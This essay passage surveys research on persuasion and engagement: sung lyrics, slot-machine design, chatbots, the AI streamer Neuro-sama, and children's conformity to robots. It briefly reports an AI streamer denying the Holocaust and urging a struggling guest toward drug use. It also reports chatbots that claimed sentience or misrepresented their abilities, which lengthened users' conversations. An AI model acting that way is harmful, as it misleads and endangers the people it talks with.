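Singing can also make words seem deeper. In Russo and Thompson's experiment in *The attribution of meaning and emotion to song lyrics*, people judged the lyrics of familiar songs more meaningful when sung than when spoken. They found unfamiliar songs more meaningful after hearing them repeatedly. For some songs, the music also affected whether the lyrics' message seemed positive or negative. Russo and Thompson suggest that familiar music brings up personal associations, which listeners then attribute to the lyrics.

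This result comes closest to showing that a tune makes a political line more convincing. But people can find a line meaningful without believing it, as they do with most love songs.

Song lyrics seem to influence people, at least briefly. *New research reveals the powerful psychological impact of song lyrics* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Pablo Marín-Liébana and Javier Ibias of 34 experiments. Lyrics had a medium effect on attitudes and a larger one on emotions. For example, songs about equality were associated with less prejudice. All 42 results were in the direction of the lyrics' message, which surprised Marín-Liébana. This may mean that the effect is reliable, but it could also happen if researchers left disappointing results unpublished.

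Most of these experiments took place in laboratories and measured effects straight after the song. They also tested what the lyrics were about. Marín-Liébana and Ibias leave it to later research to test whether rhythm or tempo strengthens the message.

### A confident voice

Rap is closer to speech than most singing is, so research on speaking voices may apply to it more directly. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) had 24 people record the same product review twice, once as they would normally read it and once to try to persuade a listener to buy the product. Other participants each heard one recording and said how likely they would be to buy the product and how satisfied they would be with it. Half of them also learned that the manufacturer had paid the speaker.

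In four experiments, people who tried to persuade with their voice generally succeeded. They tended to speak louder and vary their volume more, which made them sound confident. Listeners who noticed the attempt were still influenced, because the confident voice did not make the speaker seem less sincere. People usually resist wording that is obviously meant to persuade them, but they seem to resist a persuasive tone of voice less, perhaps because they assume tone is hard to fake.

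Van Zant and Berger think listeners take confidence as a sign that the speaker really holds the opinion. This inference is wrong when the voice is synthetic. Danny Bones has no opinions, and his makers can generate as many confident readings of a line as they like. A listener who thinks he is a real man would probably still make the inference. It is less clear whether people make it when they know the voice is artificial.

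The studies looked at ordinary people reading aloud, often about products, and the effect may be weaker in music. The beat and production largely determine how loudly and quickly a rapper delivers a line, and listeners probably expect rap to be forceful, so they may not take a forceful delivery as a sign of the rapper's own conviction.

### Does singing a claim make people believe it?

None of these experiments shows that singing a claim makes people believe it more than saying it does. Rhyme and repetition affect judgements of truth, but the experiments that found this used statements without music. The studies with music either measured memory, meaning or attitudes, or played the music behind someone talking. Around 1970, communication researchers compared protest songs with speeches and examined whether a guitar makes a message more persuasive, but they studied attitudes rather than whether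 listeners accepted a factual claim.

Researchers do not appear to have tested AI-made political songs. Siddharth Venkataramakrishnan, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it would be interesting to see whether a character like Danny Bones helps a party with outreach. We can't tell from the by-election, which Advance UK's candidate lost to the Green Party, because he might have done worse without the videos.

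A direct test would randomly assign people to hear a claim sung, hear the same words spoken at the same speed, or hear something unrelated. Researchers would ask everyone about the claim before, just after and some weeks later. Suppose singing adds 2 percentage points to the effect of speech, and answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the invented example about banning cars. Researchers who compared only the final answers would need about 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small experiments like those psychologists have run on rhyme and melody would probably miss it.

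The same test could show whether it matters that listeners know a song is AI-made. The closest evidence is about written arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages about policies moved readers by 9.74 percentage points on average, and that labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference. This finding might not apply to songs, because a song may depend more on its singer than an essay does on its writer.

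In August 2026, Spotify announced that profiles of AI-generated artists would carry a badge from September, and that it would leave these artists out of its recommendations by default. If the results for written messages apply to songs, the change to recommendations is likely to matter more than the badge, because it reduces how often people hear the songs without choosing them.

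## Slot machines, which hold players without seeming human

A slot machine takes a stake, spins some symbols, pays or doesn't pay, and is ready for the next stake a few seconds later. It doesn't converse, and nothing in its design suggests that it thinks or feels, yet some people play for hours. It therefore shows how much a machine can engage people without appearing to have a mind. In 1994, though, the psychologist Mark Griffiths recorded regular players of British fruit machines as they thought aloud, and some talked about the machine as if it had moods, but these remarks were a small part of what they said.

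### Why uncertain payouts keep people playing

A variable-ratio schedule gives a reward after a number of actions that varies around an average. Slot machines use a similar schedule, called random-ratio, in which every play has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results.

If one slot machine pays on every tenth play and another gives each play a one-in-ten chance, both pay about 100 times over 1,000 plays. Someone who has just won on the regular machine can be sure of losing the next nine plays, so that is an obvious time to leave. On the random machine, every play has the same chance of winning, so no moment is a better time to leave than any other.

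Now suppose both machines secretly stop paying. The table shows how likely each run of losses would be if the machine were still working normally.

| Losses in a row | Pays every tenth play | One-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Impossible | 35% |
| 20 | Impossible | 12% |
| 30 | Impossible | 4% |
| 44 | Impossible | Just under 1% |

After ten losses, a player can be sure that the regular machine has changed, but the same player could lose 30 times on the random machine and still reasonably blame bad luck.

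People and animals persist longer after rewards stop if they were previously rewarded only some of the time. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* discusses this effect in gambling, where frequent gamblers take longer than occasional ones to give up when the wins stop. This may be because years of gambling made them persistent or because persistent people gamble more. The paper also cites a warning that the evidence from gambling is sparse. Experiments on this effect usually remove wins altogether, while casino machines continue to pay out, so the experiments only approximate how people react to a long losing streak.

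### Speed, sounds and losses presented as wins

Lotteries pay out at random too, so uncertainty alone can't explain what is special about slot machines. One difference is that a lottery player may wait days for a result, while someone who bets ten times a minute on a slot machine gets 600 an hour.

*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017), a review of 51 studies, cites research in which people who gambled on machines needed treatment sooner after they started than other gamblers did. The speed of play may be part of the reason, but machines also seem to attract more people with depression. *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* even mentions some evidence that long gaps between bets help keep lottery players going. Speed more obviously affects how much someone can lose in an evening.

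Modern machines also let people bet on many lines of symbols at once. If a player bets 0.05 on each of 20 lines, for a total of 1.00, and one line pays 0.30, the player has lost 0.70, but the machine plays a winning sound and displays the 0.30 as a win. If three spins in ten end this way, one returns 8.00 and six return nothing, the player hears the winning sound four times but comes out ahead on only one spin and loses 1.10 overall.

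People seem to react to these results as wins, at least at first. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* describes an experiment that measured skin conductance, which reflects sweating and rises with excitement. In people new to slot machines, skin conductance rose as much after a disguised loss as after a real win, and more than after an ordinary loss. Barton and colleagues found that players generally overestimated their winnings when a game had many disguised losses.

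Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, tested how much sound contributes to players mistaking disguised losses for wins. Participants played a realistic simulator once with the usual positive sounds after disguised losses and once with negative sounds after all losses. Players normally pause longer after a win before spinning again. With the negative sounds, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses, and they estimated that they had won less often. This is good evidence that the sound contributes to the mistake, because disguised losses cost players money in both versions. However, the shorter pauses don't show that players would have stopped gambling sooner.

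### Near misses and the failed replications

On a slot machine that pays for three cherries, two cherries and a lemon seem close to a win. In 1953 the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested that such near misses encourage people to keep playing and cost the owner nothing. Some manufacturers have made near misses more common than they would be by chance, weighting the reels so that jackpot symbols often stop just above or below the winning line.

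Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, explain what is odd about Skinner's idea that near misses keep people playing. A near miss on a slot machine gives the player no information about the next spin, whereas a basketball shot that nearly goes in gives useful information about technique. They also found serious problems in the experiments usually cited for Skinner's idea.

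In one of these, by Kassinove and Schare, near misses made up 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. The researchers then removed all wins and near misses, and people played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more times, respectively. Many writers concluded that 30% is the ideal rate, and *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still presents it as ideal. But the number of extra plays varied so much in the 30% group that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference. It is also strange that near misses would have affected play after they were removed.

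In another well-known experiment, by Cote and colleagues, people played longer if near misses continued after the wins had stopped. But the opening phase had 12 near misses and 9 wins, and a near miss came just before every win. Players who saw a near miss had a 75% chance of winning next time, so they could reasonably take it as a sign that a win was coming. Near misses on real machines don't predict wins in this way. Later attempts to repeat the main experiments mostly failed to reproduce their results, and an analysis of 36 people's play on casino roulette terminals found no sign that near misses kept them playing.

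In their own tests, Pisklak and colleagues trained pigeons to peck for food on a simple three-reel display, then stopped all wins and replaced them with either near misses or losses that looked less like wins. In one version, eight pigeons pecked an average of 613 times with near misses and 784 times without. In another, the averages for eight pigeons were 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant difference among 178 students who played a similar game for money.

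Unlike casino gamblers, the students gained an average of 3 cents per play until the wins stopped, because each play cost 5 cents and one in five won 40 cents. The test may also be insensitive. In a final experiment, pigeons clearly learned that a signal reliably predicted food, but seeing it did not make them peck for longer once the food had stopped. If a signal that strong has no effect, the failure to find an effect of near misses is weaker evidence that they have none.

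The near-miss effect has more support on other measures. In *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022), people said near misses made them keener to continue, and they played faster and placed larger bets straight afterwards. They also found near misses more pleasant than ordinary losses, the reverse of the original study's result. *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, describes a 2020 experiment in which near misses on scratch cards increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought.

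Near misses therefore seem to affect what players do in the next few seconds more reliably than how long they play, but faster, larger bets still cost money. According to the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, near misses may also have more effect on people with gambling problems, and Pisklak would like other researchers to test this group.

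### The machine zone

All these explanations assume that people play to win. Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist who interviewed gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas, questioned this in her 2012 book *Addiction by Design*. Heavy players told her that they played to stay in the "machine zone", a state in which they stopped noticing time, money, their bodies and other people. Some disliked a big win because it interrupted them.

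Schüll attributes the zone partly to design. Buttons replaced levers, credits replaced coins, and a more comfortable seat gave people one less reason to get up. Several of her interviewees dealt with people all day at work and liked the machine partly because they did not have to deal with anyone.

Many of the gamblers Schüll interviewed were in serious trouble, so her book can't show how common the zone is among ordinary players. Psychologists have studied a similar state, which they call "dark flow". They ask people after a session how much they agree with statements such as "I lost connection with the outside world", quoted in *Cross-Cultural Studies Into Gambling Consumption Behavior*.

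In *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021) had 110 gamblers play two slot machine simulators, one with a single payline and one with many. The gamblers reported deeper absorption in the multiline game, which gives small payouts more often, including losses disguised as wins, and is busier to watch and listen to. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters, but neither game had any human features, so absorption doesn't depend on them.

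This result fits Schüll's account better than a simple theory of rare, unpredictable rewards. If rarity held people, a game with more frequent payouts should hold them less. Frequent small rewards may keep people absorbed while they play, and uncertainty may keep them going through a losing streak.

### Do feeds, games and chatbots work the same way?

People who compare a social media feed or a chatbot to a slot machine usually mean that its rewards are unpredictable. Feeds and chatbots share some of a slot machine's other features, but not all.

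| Element | Social media feeds | Paid random prizes in video games | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable reward | Yes | Yes | Partly, since replies vary but most are usable |
| Money staked each time | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Near misses | No clear equivalent | Possible | An almost-right answer, which can help the user ask again |
| Losses presented as wins | No clear equivalent | A cheap prize with a fanfare | Loosely, a poor answer in confident prose |
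| Quick repetition with no natural end | Yes | Until the money runs out | Yes, but the user has to write something |

Paid random prizes in video games, often called loot boxes, are the closest match to slot machines because the player spends money on a chance. In most other parts of a video game, skill affects the result, so a near miss gives the player useful information, as it does in basketball. Feeds are endless, as slot machine play is, but users don't bet anything on them.

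Chatbots do involve some chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The same request can produce different answers, and users can regenerate a reply to try again. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied a similar kind of luck in image generators. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing descriptions of it. The researchers generated ten images from each description, so they could tell whether a participant had been lucky.

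After a lucky image, people tended to stay closer to the description they had just used and to write slightly more. They apparently partly credited their own wording for the luck, a mistake gamblers also make. The effect lasted only for the next attempt. Everyone had to make at least ten attempts, so the experiment can't show whether luck makes people stay longer.

Heavy chatbot users describe getting exactly what they want with very little effort, which is quite unlike gambling. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern across 334 Reddit entries by people who felt addicted to chatbots, a label that other researchers dispute. The users mentioned characters and stories made to order, constant agreement and instant answers. Two of the researchers had earlier proposed that unpredictable replies might encourage compulsive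 use, but the features the study linked to heavy use in the Reddit entries did not include unpredictability.

This is only weak evidence against the slot-machine comparison, because people may not notice that uncertainty is affecting them, and one user blamed the unmatched variety of new responses for destroying their attention span. Shen and colleagues do see one strong similarity: chatbots, like endlessly scrolling feeds, have no natural stopping point.

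Chat logs suggest that social content, which slot machines lack, matters more. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after one that did not. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. Such messages may hold people, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to send and receive them.

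Researchers do not appear to have randomly varied how unpredictable a chatbot's replies are and measured how long people stay. If the theory of partial reward applies to chatbots, people who are used to getting a good answer nearly every time should give up fairly quickly when the answers get worse, so a chatbot's hold on them would be very different from a slot machine's. Unpredictability can also be enjoyable in itself, as it is for viewers of the AI streamer Neuro-sama.

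### Who keeps playing, and who pays

Most people who play slot machines stop without difficulty, so the design is not irresistible. Kruger and colleagues say that only a small proportion of gamblers have problems. In the student experiment by Pisklak and colleagues, 118 of the 296 participants stopped within the first 300 plays, even though the game was paying them.

The usual reply is that the business depends on the people who don't stop. The best-known estimate, made in 2010 by Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, is that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines. The commission's estimates ranged from 22% to 60%, largely because people report their gambling losses inaccurately. Even 22% is a very large share for such a small group, but the central estimate doesn't support the common claim that problem gamblers supply most of the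 revenue. Barton and colleagues report that slot machines earned about 71% of Atlantic City's casino revenue in 2015, but that figure includes spending by all players.

The same reply applies less well to chatbots. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same from someone who sends 500 messages a day as from someone who sends five, but spends more on computing for the heavier user. If it also sells extra messages or shows advertisements, it earns more from heavy users, as a casino does.

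## Neuro-sama, an AI streamer that sings, jokes and plays games

Neuro-sama is an AI streamer, a program that performs on live video for an audience. It combines a large language model with a high-pitched synthetic voice and an animated body that looks like a girl from a Japanese cartoon. A British programmer who calls himself Vedal built and runs it. Neuro-sama chats with viewers on Twitch, a live video website, where it also plays games such as Minecraft, comments on videos and sings. The format comes from VTubers (virtual YouTubers), who are human performers that appear as animated characters, but Neuro-sama has no human performer.

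Vedal's first version of Neuro-sama, in 2018, could only play osu!, a rhythm game. He added the language model, voice and body in December 2022, and in 2023 he introduced a second, harsher character, Evil Neuro, whom fans regard as a twin sister. Tubefilter's *It’s happening* reports that on 5 January 2026 the channel had more than 160,000 active subscriptions, more than any other Twitch channel. Jynxzi, in second place, had about 74,000. The same evening, viewers broke the record for Twitch's "Hype Train", a burst of payments that lasts only as long as people keep paying.

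The channel's subscriptions peaked later that month at 343,215, the third-highest total in Twitch's history. The channel now has about a million followers, and a concert in Hollywood is scheduled for 19 December 2026. The subscription figures don't measure how many viewers paid, because one person can buy subscriptions for many others. Camila, a human VTuber, also encouraged the January record by promising to commission a new body for Neuro-sama.

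### From a chat message to a spoken reply

Viewers type messages into a chat beside the video, and the language model writes replies to some of them and to what Vedal or a guest says. If a filter finds a forbidden word or topic in the reply, the audience hears "filtered" instead. Other software turns the text into speech and subtitles and moves the animated face. Viewers react in the chat, which can prompt the next reply. Vedal has declined to explain how the speech model works.

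Neuro-sama can't answer every viewer. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, analysed about 20 hours of ordinary streams, in which viewers sent 550,628 messages, or roughly seven a second. Unlike ELIZA, which answered every line its one user typed, Neuro-sama responds to a crowd, and an individual viewer mostly watches it respond to other people. Eight of the 12 fans whom Ye and colleagues interviewed mainly watched recorded clips, which gave them no chance to write to it.

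### What fans say they enjoy

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 334 fans recruited through fan groups, social media and personal contacts. More than half watched almost daily. Asked what had first attracted them, 92% rated fun interaction between the community and the AI as important or very important, and 90% said the same of the unpredictable atmosphere. Over 90% found Neuro-sama less predictable than human VTubers.

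Fans' unprompted comments give a different picture. Wei, He and Tyson (2025), in *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?*, collected about 108,000 Reddit posts and comments and 136,000 YouTube comments from January 2023 to May 2025. They used a language model to pick out the relevant ones, found it about 96% accurate when they checked samples by hand, and grouped the comments by topic. The table shows how often some topics came up among the comments that mentioned something attractive about Neuro-sama or Evil Neuro.

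| What the comment is about | Reddit | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships between the AI characters and people | 18% | 23% |
| Style of streaming, including humour and unpredictability | 16% | 7% |
| Cuteness | 15% | 7% |
| The relationship between the two AI characters | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| Voice and singing | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Unpredictability is a less dominant part of the appeal than the survey suggests. Fans can easily agree that it matters when a questionnaire lists it, but in their own words they more often discuss how the characters get on with people. They rarely mention singing, though they may enjoy the songs without writing about them.

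Neuro-sama's viewers enjoy the surprises themselves, whereas slot machine players may keep playing partly because the rewards are unpredictable. Many of Neuro-sama's surprises are mistakes. Its wrong answer to a sum, "10 + 9 = 21", became a running joke, and one fan called it the "anti-fake mark of Neuro". Another fan, quoted by Tubefilter, says a memory upgrade led to weeks of jokes in which the program called Vedal a mosquito. Jokes like these give regular viewers something to recognise and newcomers a reason to look up earlier clips.

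Fans also turn technical and practical facts into a story. When Neuro-sama ignores an instruction, they call it teenage rebellion. Because Evil Neuro appears less often, they decided that she was the unloved child and that this made her "so twisted". Wei and colleagues found such fan-made traits in 31% of the Reddit comments about the characters' personalities and 16% of those on YouTube. Some popular fan ideas later became official, including that Evil Neuro is Neuro-sama's sister.

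Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users supplied much of the meaning in its replies and made excuses for the odd ones. Neuro-sama's fans do something similar, but they work out explanations together and write them down, so they have one ready for the next odd remark. This may be why fans are so little bothered by errors that would irritate someone using a chatbot for work.

### Shared moments and paid messages

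Evil Neuro's birthday stream upset many viewers, who thought Vedal had put less into it than into Neuro-sama's events. One fan told Ye and colleagues that the controversy had made them a firm member of "the Swarm", the fans' name for themselves. The name comes from a fantasy in which the AI rules the world with a swarm of drones. In their survey, Ye and colleagues asked whether a particular moment had turned people into regular viewers, and 19% of answers mentioned special events.

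Such moments may well create loyalty, but the survey can't show that they do. It didn't include people who saw the birthday stream and then stopped watching, or a comparison group who never saw it. Fans may also remember that stream as a turning point because the community still talks about it.

Neuro-sama's viewers can pay to affect what happens next, unlike slot machine players, who can't affect the result of a spin. Twitch lets viewers buy a highlighted message that the streamer is likely to notice. When one viewer paid to ask "What do you remember about me?", the program then asked viewers for their birthdays and "remembered" them.

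Ye and colleagues used a language model to classify the 838 paid messages in their sample of streams. About 85% were questions, commands or suggestions meant to steer the show. On the channels of Camila and Filian, two human VTubers with a similar style, more than half of the paid messages were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done. Viewers who wrote in Neuro-sama's chat were also slightly more likely to buy a message (1.59%, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% on the other two channels).

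Ye and colleagues conclude that fans pay to take part in making the show. The fans' messages support this, but their stated reasons for paying are more traditional. Of those who had ever paid, 81% said they wanted to express affection for Neuro-sama and 77% said they wanted to support Vedal. These motives are compatible with wanting to take part, since someone can pay out of affection and use the message to ask a question.

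Their claim that this makes income steadier is weaker. They compared the channels using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every stream earns the same and close to 1 if one stream earns everything. Neuro-sama scored 0.24 and the human VTubers 0.35 and 0.41. But they deliberately left out special events, and 68% of the paying fans in their survey paid mainly on special occasions. Including a night like 5 January would probably make Neuro-sama's income look much less steady.

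### The programmer on the show

Vedal appears on the stream as a small green turtle, often sitting on Neuro-sama's head. He argues with the program, fixes its code in front of viewers and takes their suggestions for improvements. Fans describe the two as a weary father and his spoiled daughter.

*What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes a study in which Wanyan Wu and Jessa Lingel followed 15 months of Neuro-sama's streams and the official fan community on Discord, a chat platform. They argue that Neuro-sama seems authentic because viewers can see what the program is and watch it change, so they accept its glitches and don't expect human behaviour. Ye and colleagues suggest that the character also seems authentic because it has no performer who could slip out of the role.

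Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on observation and interviews, and neither study compared the show with a version in which Vedal stayed hidden. There is clearer evidence that fans value having people on the show. In the comments Wei and colleagues studied, those suggesting that AI can't soon replace the human performer behind a VTuber outnumbered those suggesting that it can by more than two to one. Of the sceptical comments, 49% on Reddit and 41% on YouTube stressed the role of Vedal, the human guests and the fans.

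One commenter said they would stop watching if someone else took over the program. But Vedal was absent during the record-breaking Hype Train, so he can't be essential to every stream. Camila, who encouraged the payments that evening, may have filled a similar role.

### Playing along

Anyone who follows Neuro-sama can easily learn that it is a program, and most fans evidently know. In the survey, 72% described it as a technical project by excellent developers, 70% as a virtual friend and 69% as an "electronic daughter" who needs care. Fans could choose several descriptions, and at least 42% must have chosen both "technical project" and "virtual friend".

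Ye and colleagues call fans' attachment to Neuro-sama a transparent parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a performer the fans know to be artificial. The theory of parasocial relationships usually assumes that people respond to a character as if it were a real person. Neuro-sama's fans, however, can discuss a software update and talk about her as a daughter who is growing up in the same conversation.

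Neuro-sama is often rude to viewers and guests, and fans mostly find this funny. According to Wei and colleagues, fans think the insults express nobody's real opinion, so anyone who takes offence is "a fool getting triggered by AI". Audiences also forgive human VTubers a good deal because they are playing characters, but the person behind the character might mean what they say.

This tolerance has limits. Twitch banned the channel for two weeks in January 2023 for "hateful conduct", after Neuro-sama cast doubt on the Holocaust. Some viewers were also uncomfortable when Evil Neuro kept urging a human guest, who they thought was struggling with her mental health, to mix chicken with drugs. Even if viewers treat the AI as a character, what it says might hurt a real guest.

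Pretence could make viewers easier or harder to persuade. Viewers who think a program has no opinions may dismiss whatever it says about politics, or they may be less likely to argue with a claim made as a joke. The four studies measured engagement, attachment and, to some extent, whether people saw a mind in the program, but none measured whether watching Neuro-sama changed anyone's beliefs.

### Do some viewers believe it has feelings?

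In *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, Hu and Freeman (2026) sampled 1,891 comments from a Neuro-sama fan channel on YouTube and sorted them by theme. Some commenters interpreted technical faults as feelings. One took a mistimed blush as secret embarrassment. Another thought Neuro-sama had misspelled a word on purpose so that a guest couldn't read the subtitles, and called this "next-level awareness".

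Comments like these could still be part of the game, but others discuss consciousness directly. After one stream, a viewer reported hours of philosophical discussion in the fans' chat rooms, and another asked how long people could go on denying that something is a duck if it walks, swims, flies and quacks like one. These comments are better evidence that some viewers seriously consider whether the program has a mind, which is different from believing that it does. Other commenters disagreed, and one wrote that the AI characters "don't actually feel the emotions".

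The researchers can't say how common either view is. They kept only comments of more than ten words, which removed many quick jokes and probably made the audience look more earnest than it is. They also drew on a fan channel, so casual viewers are probably missing. Ye and colleagues asked their 12 interviewees whether Neuro-sama had "real" emotions but did not report how many said yes. Two interviewees said they responded to it as they would to a person, and another compared their affection for it to liking anime, comics and games.

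Strong emotion doesn't settle whether fans believe Neuro-sama has feelings, because people also cry over characters in films. In the survey, 99% of fans said they were fond of Neuro-sama, 98% found the streams comforting, and over half felt sad when it had technical problems. When the program asked Vedal whether he loved it, viewers urged him to "say it back". They may have believed it needed to hear this or wanted a good scene.

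Emotions that begin in a game can still have serious consequences. About 9% of the comments in Hu and Freeman's sample raised concerns about emotional harm. One viewer complained that people can't switch from sadness to cheerfulness as quickly as the AI does. Another said that Vedal had received death threats after an upsetting stream, though the researchers did not confirm this. Someone who threatens Vedal over how he treats the program may believe that it suffers, or may be furious with him as the author of a story they love.

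Watching with an audience could make people either more or less likely to believe that Neuro-sama has feelings. Its viewers constantly remind each other that it is software, while a person alone with a companion chatbot has nobody to laugh at a strange reply. But viewers also see thousands of people treating Neuro-sama as a daughter, which might make a newcomer take the idea that it has feelings more seriously. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning newcomers to watch the same streams with or without the chat, and then asking what they think the program can feel.

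### Other AI streamers

Design Observer's *Synthetic ‘Vtubers’ rock Twitch* (2026) cites an estimate that there are thousands of AI streamers. It also reports that Neuro-sama's fans bought most of the space on a digital artboard meant to highlight many human creators' work, and filled it with pictures of the two characters. FroggyLoch, a human VTuber, objects that a language model offers no real companionship and only shows people "what they think you want to see". That criticism fits a flattering chatbot better than it fits Neuro-sama, whose fans enjoy being insulted.

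Audiences don't welcome every AI streamer. When a human streamer called N3on announced in September 2026 that an AI version of him would stream around the clock, people accused him of selling out (Ocho, 2026, *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*). He then said the stream was not AI after all. Neuro-sama did not replace a performer whom fans already followed, and its audience had almost four years to build jokes and stories around it. Either difference might explain its warmer reception.

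## Talking toys and robots with children

Most of Neuro-sama's fans know they are watching a program and enjoy pretending otherwise. Toy makers now sell bears, bunnies and robots that run on language models, and a four-year-old talking to one has much less experience to draw on than those fans do. The main evidence that machines sway children more easily than adults is one small experiment from 2018. Whether talking toys hold children's attention for long is even less certain.

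### Snap, Crackle and Pop

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. A participant looks at a line and says which of three other lines has the same length. The answer is obvious, but several other people answer first, and in most rounds they all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group in 32% of those rounds.

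Vollmer and colleagues replaced the other people with three Nao robots named Snap, Crackle and Pop. Each was 58 centimetres tall and had its own voice and eye colour. After answering, a robot sometimes turned to look at the participant for 1.5 seconds. The experimenter made eye contact with the robots while explaining the task, as if they were participants too. The robots gave the wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

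Sixty adults took the test, 20 of them alone, 20 with three people and 20 with the robots. Those with people made many more mistakes in the 12 rounds than those who were alone, and 83% of their mistakes matched the group's answer. Those with robots did about as well as those who were alone.

The children were 43 pupils aged seven to nine at a primary school near Plymouth in England. The 22 who sat with robots made more mistakes than the 21 who were alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. If the robots had simply distracted them, the children should have done worse in the other six rounds too.

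Of the mistakes these children made in the 12 rounds, 74% matched the robots' answer. The children usually answered correctly, so they did not copy the robots 74% of the time. The University of Plymouth said at the time that children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots. If those scores are for the 12 rounds, children gave the robots' wrong answer in about one round in five, and they would have made some of these mistakes without the robots.

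The children also answered aloud, in front of the robots. In Asch's own research, people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group. Some children may therefore have known the right answer but not wanted to disagree, which is different from being persuaded.

Nobody knows why the adults resisted. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that adults may not see small robots as their peers, but they didn't ask participants what they thought of the robots or how well they thought the robots could see. An earlier experiment with four Nao robots also found no effect on adults. But in a 2018 study by Nicole Salomons and colleagues, adults played a game with no objectively right answer and switched to the choice three robots had made in 29% of the critical rounds, compared with 6% when they couldn't see the robots' choices. Many stopped following the robots after a poor choice. Adults may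 therefore still follow robots when unsure of the answer, even though they can resist robots that are plainly wrong.

Vollmer and colleagues didn't test children alongside other children, so we can't tell whether robots put more or less pressure on a child than classmates would. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who took the robots seriously. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this would still be a form of peer pressure, because real robots also belong to somebody. A teddy bear bought by a parent also has an adult's approval.

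Research suggests that children become more selective about what they ask voice assistants as they grow up. Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch found in 2022 that older children in particular would turn to a voice assistant for facts but to a person for personal information.

### Voices that are easier to hear

Children may also believe a voice partly because they can hear it clearly. Bernard, Proust and Clément (2014), in *The medium helps the message*, tested this with children aged three to five in Lyon, France. In the first experiment, 81 children heard two cartoon women disagree about which box held an object such as a ball. The researchers had added a low roar, like a waterfall, to both recordings and made it louder in one. In the second experiment, 78 children heard two women disagree about which way a lost dog had gone. The table shows how often children chose the answer from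 the clearer recording. Guessing would give 50%.

| Age | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 62.1% |

The four- and five-year-olds chose the clearer recording more often than chance. They could also repeat the noisier sentences, so they had understood both. They showed no preference for the woman who was easier to hear. These results fit the idea that a statement can seem truer to children when it is easier to process, as it does for adults.

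The three-year-olds were less influenced by this, apparently because they hardly noticed the difference in sound. They tended to choose whichever woman had spoken last. Because a cue can't sway a child who doesn't notice it, younger children are not simply more suggestible than older ones.

The effect is modest, and the children had no other information to rely on. Bernard and colleagues did not test adults in the same way, so the results can't show that children are more susceptible. The results also don't mean that children will believe a toy over a parent, since a cheap speaker inside a plush bear may well be harder to hear than a parent in the same room.

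### Alive, clever or able to be hurt

In 2023 Teresa Flanagan, Gavin Wong and Tamar Kushnir asked 127 children aged four to eleven about Amazon's Alexa and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The children mostly thought neither would feel a pinch or a tickle. But they thought Alexa, unlike the Roomba, could think and get upset if someone was mean to it. Children of all ages said it was wrong to hit or yell at either machine, though the older ones were slightly more willing to allow it.

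Older children can have similarly mixed views. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, until an experimenter put it in a closet despite its objections. In interviews afterwards, most said that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be a friend. They thought it deserved fair treatment, but also that people could buy and sell it and that it should not have a vote. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see it as having a mind, but more than half still did.

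The children who said that people may buy and sell Robovie weren't just mistaking it for a person. Kahn and his colleagues have suggested that children may be forming a new category for such machines, between living things and objects. Adults make similar distinctions when they rate language models high on reasoning and low on bodily feelings.

It is hard to tell how much of this is play. In an earlier study by Kahn's group, 80 preschool children said much the same things about a robot dog and a stuffed one. But they were more often wary of the robot dog or tried to get a response from it, and they more often mistreated the stuffed dog or pretended that it was moving by itself. If a child says that a talking bear has feelings, we should at least check whether the child says the same about a silent one.

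Sherry Turkle, the MIT psychologist who wrote about the ELIZA effect in the 1990s, is more worried. For her 2026 book *Artificial Intimacy*, she interviewed parents whose children are convinced there is a person inside the computer or phone. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) quotes her view that AI is affecting "basic childhood processes of distinguishing people from inanimate objects".

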